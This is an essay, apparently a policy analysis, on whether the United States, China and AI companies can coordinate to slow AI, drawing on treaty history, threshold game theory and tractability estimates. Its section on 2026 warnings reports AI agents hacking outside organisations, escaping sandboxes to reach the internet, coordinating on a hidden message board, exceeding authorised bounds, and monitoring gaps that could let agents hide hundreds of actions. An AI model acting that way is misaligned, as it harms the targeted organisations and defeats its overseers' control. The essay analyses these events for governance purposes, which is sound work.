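The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used all three of Barrett's devices. It could take effect only after at least eleven parties had joined, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. But it also had an easier task. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and yield about $3.6 trillion in benefits. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if the United States had acted alone, so it had no reason to hold out. Cheating on the protocol also leaves traces in the air, which secret AI training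 does not. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical were rising. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The Soviet Union helped to launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action by the Security Council. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the West learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers in a police state, where people who might talk fear punishment.

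The nuclear treaties are the best evidence that enemies can verify each other's compliance with an agreement, but they also show that verification doesn't guarantee that either side will stay in it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while inspectors watched. Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with helping to make that treaty possible. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it. Russia suspended its part in the last remaining treaty, New START, in 2023, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

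Nuclear safeguards also rest on controlling a scarce material. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, compares tracking AI chips to tracking the material for bombs, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines which nuclear inspection tools might be useful for AI. The comparison works better for a short agreement than for a long one, because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability halves every eight months, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate.

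### Where the diplomacy stands

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei ranks the agreements that the United States and China might make, from narrow bans to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A narrow ban could survive with weak verification if it covered something neither country wanted to do, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons. A speed limit would need much stronger verification, since inspectors would have to know how much research AI was doing inside each company, and a country that cheated could gain a growing lead.

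So far the United States and China have made only fairly narrow agreements. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade consultations, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026".

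On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Harack and colleagues consider rules on AI weapons among the hardest to verify, even after five years of work. The understanding will therefore hold only if both armies would have kept humans involved anyway.

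It is less clear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a speech in which Bessent said the dialogue existed and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA and The Straits Times report the leaders' understanding but mention neither a separate meeting nor an exchange of methods.

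Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. But Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing China's state news agency, reports that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed, because China is behind but still close enough to believe it can catch up.

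If China were further behind, the United States might not need a pact. *America First*, an online essay, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether that country could slow down alone. That could work while the American lead lasted. But the Trump administration cites the lead as a reason to continue. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" because its models were the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones.

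The incident channel is probably the easiest part of the September agreement to carry out, because it doesn't require either country to slow down. In the same VOA article, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. China already requires companies to register and test their models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). No national law in the United States requires AI companies to report serious incidents, so Washington could learn of an accident too late to warn Beijing.

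## Whether warnings would come in time and be acted on

News of an accident prevents a catastrophe only if it changes what companies and governments do next. That may depend on how precisely the news shows them where the danger begins. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) extended his work on treaties to threats with a threshold, a point beyond which disaster follows. The paper is about climate change, but Barrett notes that the model can also fit overfishing and antibiotic resistance. If everybody knows where the threshold is and crossing it would do enough damage, countries are in a trust game, and a treaty can keep them from crossing it. If they don't know where it is, they are usually back in a prisoner's dilemma.

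### Why the position of the threshold matters

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten countries loses 1 point for every unit of restraint it supplies. If their total restraint falls short of the threshold, a catastrophe takes 15 points from every country.

If everyone knows that the threshold is 50, the countries can avert the catastrophe by supplying 5 units each. A country that withheld its share would save 5 but bring on the catastrophe and lose 15, so no country wants to break the arrangement. This is a trust game, because no country wants to supply 5 units alone either, since they would be wasted.

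Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely. The countries need to contribute 60 units to be safe, or 6 each. A country that withholds its share saves 6 and leaves the total at 54, which creates a 30% risk of a catastrophe in which it loses 15. Its average loss from that risk is only 4.5, so it withholds. The others reason in the same way, and every country loses 15 instead of 6.

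| Threshold | Each country's share | Saved by withholding it | Risk this creates | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 15 |
| Between 45 and 55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 55% | 8.25 |
| Between 40 and 60 | 6 | 6 | 30% | 4.5 |

The arrangement holds only if the range is no more than 15 units wide. In a wider range, withholding one unit raises the risk by less than one in fifteen, so the country's expected loss rises by less than the 1 it saves.

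Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect. If each country could lose anything from 10 to 20, a country that goes by the average would still expect to lose 15.

The loss also has to be large, sometimes much larger than the loss that would make prevention worthwhile for the group. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries are better off as a group if they avoid a catastrophe that costs each of them at least 50, but they can rely on each other to avoid it only if it costs each of them at least 420. Restraint in that example also brings smaller benefits to everyone, so a country that doesn't do its share still benefits from the others' restraint.

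### Experiments with students

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people would pay to avoid crossing a known threshold. In the version Barrett discusses, ten groups of six students played for real money. Each student had €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. Students kept whatever they had left if the fund reached €120; otherwise, each had a 90% chance of losing it.

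A student in a group that shared the burden equally would go home with €20, while one in a group that gave nothing could expect €4 on average. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett thinks the others almost certainly failed because the students, unlike governments, weren't allowed to talk to each other.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, students communicated by proposing a target for the group and pledging a number of chips, but neither was binding.

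When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups succeeded. When they knew the target but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. In the other 20 groups, the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and every group failed. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of success, and the other four had at most a 20% chance.

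The groups that failed would have gained a lot by working together. If all ten members had bought 20 chips, each would have left with €30, including a €20 allowance that they couldn't spend on chips. If nobody had bought any, each would have left with €16. But a student who bought another expensive chip paid €1, got €0.05 back and lowered the risk of losing €15 by at most one percentage point, which was worth €0.15. The most common choice was to buy only the ten cheap chips. Students in these groups pledged about as much as the others, roughly 15 chips each, but bought about eight.

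Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the range of possible targets in a further experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With these prices, their theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than 15.8 chips.

| Where the target could lie | Groups certain to reach it | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
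| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The six remaining groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of success. In the last three rows, only one of the 30 groups had any chance of success, and it was 7%. The results in the first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same sessions and don't count as a replication.

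These results suggest a warning has to be very precise to change behaviour. Evidence that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would have removed most of the uncertainty, but the groups would still have failed. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a climate threshold may never come, may be false alarms, or may come too late for anyone to do much.

### How far this applies to AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it. As in the experiments, a catastrophe could hurt everyone, restraint means giving something up, and the parties can make promises that nobody enforces. Even when the target was known, both failures in the 2012 experiment happened because a single student bought far fewer chips than pledged. One reckless AI developer could likewise make an otherwise successful agreement fail.

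In the experiments, cooperation collapsed when the location of a threshold was uncertain, but not when only its consequences were. So governments might be able to cooperate without agreeing on exactly how bad an AI catastrophe would be, as long as they agreed on what would cause it. Mengesha applies the experiments to AI, but he incorrectly writes that either kind of uncertainty makes cooperation collapse.

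They would also have to agree that the danger exists. The experimenters told the students that there was a threshold, whereas some governments and researchers doubt that AI has one.

Coordination on AI is also harder because a country that holds out gains a competitive advantage, whereas a student who bought no chips only saved money. In the ten-country example with a threshold between 45 and 55, an expected advantage of 3 would be enough to make a country withhold its share.

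But human extinction would be far worse than losing €15. If the catastrophe in the example cost each country 150 instead of 15, countries could still cooperate when the point where the danger began was uncertain by a range of up to 150 units. Governments that feared extinction might therefore hold back even if they had only a very vague idea of where that point was.

The students also chose only once, whereas AI developers see one incident after another and can change course. Each incident might show more clearly where the danger lies. But if nothing terrible follows, people may conclude that the threshold is further away than they thought.

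### The warnings of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to a report covered in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

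That summer, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States for tools to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to a press report listed in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief (2026). *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes many people becoming far more alarmed as they learned more about the July breach. For months, OpenAI had trained models that had access to a shared message board, and it noticed this only after the attack.

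On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products also continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

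On 12 September Amodei published his first essay calling for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. By 14 September President Trump had rejected new guardrails, and Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

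OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In its account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said that during the pause it set agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI then repaired these flaws. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI reported fixing the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

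On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. He still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In early December OpenAI was training its most advanced models again, while Anthropic was still delaying its next one.

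### What companies did alone and together

Each company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Anthropic's delay is longer, at six weeks, and Amodei calls it substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay is about 12% to 23% of such a lead. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time. The company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

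Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The essay still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

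The companies publicly endorsed a slower pace but did not agree on a joint pause. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that they held private talks about a new safety body. When Anthropic announced its delay, the heads of OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become.

The closest thing to a joint commitment is the voluntary White House Accord. Its signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

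None of these steps was legally binding, and in November the federal bills that would bind the companies were still proposals. Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company comply.

### Whether the warnings worked

These events give some support to Barnett's expectation that danger will prompt a response. Within five months of the July breach, two leading companies had interrupted valuable work and rivals had publicly agreed on the need to slow down, although no one had died. Amodei also argues that good practice spreads without laws, because candidates who choose Anthropic for its safety measures tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then copy the measures. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence.

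Sceptics can point out that the response was brief and voluntary, while AI development was accelerating. In the autumn METR estimated, from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff, that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace continues, progress that used to take a year will take six months, or about seven and a half months with the delay.

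The response also resembles what students did when the threshold was uncertain. They proposed ambitious targets and then mostly bought the cheap chips. An 11-day pause to repair security flaws is probably cheap for a company that needs to repair them anyway. Anthropic's delay may be more expensive. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

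The warnings were also late. OpenAI missed its agents' message board for months, and Anthropic made its disclosure more than three months after some of its tests began to go wrong. If models become more capable during such a delay, a developer could discover the first sign of a serious problem only after it had grown much worse.

Some sceptics doubt that even a disaster would bring strict rules, because Covid-19 killed millions of people and still didn't lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. However, scientists disagree about whether research caused the pandemic, so the lesson was unclear, whereas the cause of what happened in July 2026 was known within days.

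A warning can also speed up a race. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States built the bomb first rather than seeking an international ban. An alarming demonstration of AI could likewise convince a government that the technology is too powerful to leave to a rival. Bessent already makes a similar argument for staying ahead of China.

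But Szilard was warning about a weapon that would work for whoever built it. The July breach showed that AI agents could break into a well-defended company and that their own developer had failed to contain them. An army might want that ability but should worry about the failure to contain it. Officials who notice only the ability will want to build faster. An accident that mainly hurts the developer or its own country should therefore be a better argument for restraint than a demonstration of what AI could do to an enemy.

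### Deciding on a response in advance

After an incident, a company has to decide how to respond with rivals watching and revenue at risk. Several proposals would have it decide beforehand. OpenAI has already promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and describes its August pause as an example of keeping that promise. But OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

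Mengesha proposes a public registry that would make such promises specific. A government body would publish scenarios, for example one in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but can't improve itself further. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services such as power, and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The body would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

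With a registry, each company would know how its rivals had promised to respond, which is what players need in a trust game. Companies may resist because fixed triggers limit their freedom. Mengesha also warns that triggers are hard to set. If they go off too easily, people lose faith in them and press for weaker standards, and if they are set too high, harm builds up unnoticed.

Other proposals would make several parties stop at once. Fudan University describes a plan for leading laboratories in different countries to pause together, subject to verification. Amodei wants a law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily begun waiting 14 days, except for safety work.

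A trigger of this kind replaces an unknown threshold with one that everyone can identify. For example, companies could agree to all pause if any company's agents attacked an outside organisation without permission. The July breach would have met that condition. But crossing an agreed line doesn't in itself cause a catastrophe, so a company may still prefer to cross it. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. In the example with a threshold between 40 and 60, a country gained 1.5 on average by withholding its share, so an enforceable penalty above 1.5 would restore the trust game.

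## How much work on governance could change the outcome

Someone deciding whether to spend money or a career on AI regulation needs to know how much difference the extra work would make. People who compare charitable causes call this tractability. EA Forum's *Tractability* defines it as the degree to which a given increase in resources would solve a problem. A forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, uses it in a formula:

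good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources, so it is larger when fewer people work on the problem.

A law's tractability is how much a given amount of extra work would raise its chance of passing. If a year's work raises the chance of a treaty from 5% to 10%, the work is valuable even though the treaty will probably fail. If a law has a 90% chance of passing with or without help, helping it is a waste of time. So people who call work on regulation pointless have to show that the work wouldn't change the odds, not just that regulation is unlikely.

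The post argues that few problems people seriously consider are ten times less tractable than a typical one. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of resources has roughly the same chance of solving it, and the post takes 10% as typical. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. The exceptions are problems that are impossible in theory, that nobody has a plan for, or where the next doubling would help unusually little.

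AI regulation is possible in theory, and people have proposed plenty of plans for it, but the last exception may apply. A commenter on the post points out that when Covid-19 emerged, doubling vaccine funding from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a lot. Politics has similar thresholds. If a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, a campaign that raises its support from 50 to 55 doesn't pass it, though it may make the last five votes easier to win.

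### The sorting problem

Regulation may come without extra work on governance if light rules are enough and everyone's interests align. Extra work may also achieve little if the necessary rules are burdensome and rivals are competing for a large prize. It matters most in cases between these, such as a trust game in which both sides would hold back if research or diplomacy could assure each that the other would too.

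In this invented example, nobody knows which of the three situations is real. Regulation would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in each.

| | Probability | Rise in the chance of adoption from extra work | Expected fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 2 points | 0.06 points |
| Hard | 0.3 | 1 point | 0.03 points |
| In between | 0.4 | 10 points | 0.40 points |
| Total | | | 0.49 points |

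The in-between case contributes 0.4 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.40 points, or about 82% of the total fall of 0.49 points. If the catastrophe were human extinction, a fall of that size would save about 40 million living people on average.

Past successes would be a misleading guide to where effort makes a difference. Suppose that without extra work the chance of adoption is 90% in the easy case, 2% in the hard case and 40% in between. About 62% of the rules that passed would then come from the easy case, and campaigners who claimed credit for those rules would mostly be wrong.

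People who disagree about the outlook would choose different probabilities:

| Easy | Hard | In between | Expected fall in risk | Share from the in-between case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.83 points | 96% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.49 points | 82% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 points | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 points | 50% |

Someone who expects self-interest to bring restraint might choose the third row, and someone who expects competition to win might choose the last. The totals in those two rows are close, and the highest total in the table is only about four times the lowest. The assumption that effort adds 10 points in the in-between case matters more. If effort added only 1 point there, the total in the original example would fall from 0.49 to 0.13.

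Regulation might reduce risk more in the hard case, because a technology that nations fight over could also be more dangerous. But even if regulation removed all 100 points of risk there, the hard case would contribute only 0.3 points, still less than the in-between case.

So far the example has ignored the cost of rules that turn out to be unnecessary. A rule that removes 10 points of risk prevents a catastrophe in 10 out of 100 possible futures. In the other 90, people bear its cost for nothing. If that cost is a fraction v of the loss from a catastrophe, the effort is worth

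0.049 × (10 − 90v)

points of risk, where 0.049 is the overall rise in the chance of adoption. With the invented costs used earlier for light rules, a pause and a ban, v is 0.1%, 2% and 20%. The effort is then worth 0.49, 0.40 and −0.39 points. It turns negative once v is above about 11%, so someone who thinks that a lasting ban would forfeit enormous benefits should want less effort to go into passing one, even if the effort would succeed.

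The total also turns negative if the work backfires and lowers the chance of adoption in the in-between case by more than 2.25 points. Another commenter on the tractability post reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who has overseen grants for AI governance, found almost all the projects he looked into as likely to do harm as good. This is second-hand, but it is a reason to care more about which projects get money than about the total amount given. If half the projects raised the chance of adoption by 10 points and half lowered it by 10, the in-between case would contribute nothing.

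### Which obstacle each kind of work removes

| Kind of work | Obstacle it could remove | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Neither side can tell whether the other is complying | Weak checks create false confidence |
| Shared evidence about danger | Governments disagree about the risk | A demonstration of AI's power encourages a race |
| Sharing the gains from AI | Some parties would lose by an agreement | A rival keeps what it received and races anyway |
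| Coalitions of middle powers | The United States and China can each block a global deal | China sees a hostile bloc |
| Drafting rules before a crisis | Leaders are willing to act but have no text | A bad draft becomes law in a hurry |
| Acting alone | Nobody wants to go first | The most careful developer falls behind |

Verification research fits the in-between case best, because it gives players in a trust game a way to check that the others are cooperating. The AI workers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for tools to slow development because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. There is no direct evidence yet that better tools lead to AI agreements. The best indirect evidence is the 1987 missile treaty, which new inspection methods helped make possible. Verification research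 could take about five years, so it has to start long before anyone is ready to sign an agreement.

Companies that want to slow down together face an obstacle that is easier to remove. Competitors who agree to limit their output may be breaking antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei thinks governments may have to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A narrow exemption would do the public little harm if companies couldn't use it to fix prices.

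Evidence about danger helps most when everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement partly because it would help create this "common knowledge". Governments have much less of it between them. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that in mid-November the American and Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents was not yet working, and officials relied on direct contact with each other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war are still lacking. Writing such scenarios takes few resources, and both governments could use them without revealing secrets.

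Current American policy makes it harder to share AI's gains with China. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both support three bills to tighten export controls, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A longer American lead could leave more time for safety work. But it would also give China less reason to believe an American offer to share the benefits later, unless the United States made clear how China could get the controls lifted.

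The United States has been more willing to share with its partners. In November it joined Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in signing a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, which would also make chips easier to count under a future treaty. But the group doesn't include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which have the most control over the supply of advanced chips, and the declaration isn't about AI safety. China responded by criticising "closed, exclusive groupings".

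### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect that binding global rules may become possible only after a crisis, and that the opportunity will be brief. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and decide who may order a shutdown. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) presented a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would set up an international body to monitor AI, ban large training runs and restrict research. Scher acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify.

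Wilkinson and colleagues base their advice on three past crises. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, governments quickly agreed on stricter rules for banks. All the major economies had suffered in the same way, people understood how the crisis had spread, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed.

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain's health service lost £92 million. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no international body had the authority to act or a plan for doing so.

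During the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization had an emergency committee and a response plan, but countries still acted independently. So existing institutions are not enough if governments don't want to use them. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the three cases to illustrate different kinds of response, so the cases can't show how much difference preparation made. Finding out would require comparing similar crises with and without a draft ready. Still, drafting takes little work, so a government loses very little if it never needs the draft.

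A crisis could also favour whoever has draft rules ready, even bad ones. Countries with little influence over the banking reforms had to accept rules that others had written. The same could happen to most of the world after an AI accident, since few countries have companies or officials who understand the most advanced systems.

### Acting alone, and what failure could cost

A company can show that strict rules are practical by adopting them first. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, defends promises to pause if safeguards are inadequate, like the one Anthropic later dropped. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

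Karnofsky would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause, but he thought a conditional promise could win far more support. People who think the danger is remote can accept it because they don't expect it to take effect. People who expect safety research to keep up can accept it too, as can people who care mainly about staying ahead of other countries. Companies could also learn from the flaws in a first attempt before anyone wrote it into law.

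The danger is that governments will treat the company's promise as sufficient. Karnofsky thought this risk was low because the industry's own standard would serve as a minimum where voters wanted stronger rules. California's SB 53 was probably the most that could pass after the governor vetoed SB 1047, though it could instead be an example of a weak rule crowding out a strong one.

A successful campaign for a weak law can still do harm if it makes a strong law less likely. For example, a push for disclosure might raise the chance of a weak law by 20 percentage points and lower the chance of a strong one by 5. If the weak law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and the strong one by 10, the campaign would lower the expected risk by 0.4 points through the weak law but raise it by 0.5 by making the strong law less likely, a net increase of 0.1 points.

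Like Barnett, Karnofsky feared that a badly designed pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI once it lapsed, if companies had been free to keep buying chips and improving algorithms. He guessed that a moratorium passed by Congress would probably do good even without international enforcement, because it would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. A pause by executive order seemed harmful to him, because enforcement would be patchy and the next president might well cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgment.

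Some researchers who favour regulation also fear that public campaigns would push companies towards safety work that looks good instead of work that reduces danger. They worry too that campaigns would make AI safety so controversial that politicians who might have quietly agreed to regulation would have to take sides.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a test of whether work on governance could change the outcome. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill's pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also call for the United States to seek agreements that would stop superintelligence everywhere. When they introduced the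 bill in September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress.

Democrats have since won both chambers, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. But President Trump opposes even mandatory licences for new models, so he would almost certainly veto the bill. Passing it before 2029 therefore belongs in the hard case. The campaign might still help by making the milder FRONTIER Act look like a compromise. It could also do damage if voters came to see AI safety as a left-wing cause. Most Republicans wanted more regulation in the summer, and losing their support would make it harder to win the Republican votes that any AI law needs in the Senate.

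### What forecasters expect

Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers any treaty "that controls or monitors AI development", so one that only monitored development would count. In October 2024, forecasters on the site, which combines many people's predictions, gave a 20% chance of such a treaty by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040. The forecasts are two years old and don't reflect events in 2026.

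Forecasters thought a voluntary pause much less likely. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked about a pause in "all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons, before 2026". In June 2025, 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%. OpenAI announced its first pause in August, less than eight months after the question's deadline. That pause left much of its training running and wouldn't clearly have met the question's wording, but a second pause in September covered training of its most capable models and came close. This doesn't prove the forecasters wrong about 2025, but it shows that something they thought very unlikely nearly happened soon afterwards, following a frightening incident.

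None of these forecasts measures how much governance work could change the outcome, because a 20% chance of a treaty could be the result of enormous effort or none. Conditional questions would come closer. In Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty*, 11 people gave a 1% chance of a treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it didn't. The first condition was met and no treaty followed. Forecasters could instead estimate the chance of a treaty with and without $1 billion of government spending on verification research. The difference between the two estimates would still overstate the effect of the money, because governments that paid for such research would probably already be more willing to sign.

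### Governance or technical work

If agreements are this unlikely, it may be better to fund technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems reliable and controllable, or resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents, than governance work. A company can adopt a safety method that works without waiting for its rivals or for Congress. A hospital with secure computers is safer from AI attacks, no matter who built the AI. This work also attracts little political opposition.

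But technical work may need more time than competition allows. In 2023 Karnofsky thought there was a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, too soon for adequate protection, and that even decades might not be enough. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei says that slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the extra time for better monitoring and containment, research on making models safe, methods of seeing what happens inside them, and better tests.

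Companies also have to use the results. Imagine three companies that are equally likely to build the first dangerous system, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Researchers find a method that cuts this to 4% but slows development. If only one company uses it, the overall risk falls to 8%. If a law makes all three use it, the risk falls to 4%. One company's use of the method removes 2 percentage points and the law removes another 4, but the law can only do this if the method exists.

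The same is true of resilience. WannaCry exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's health service, had not installed the patch.

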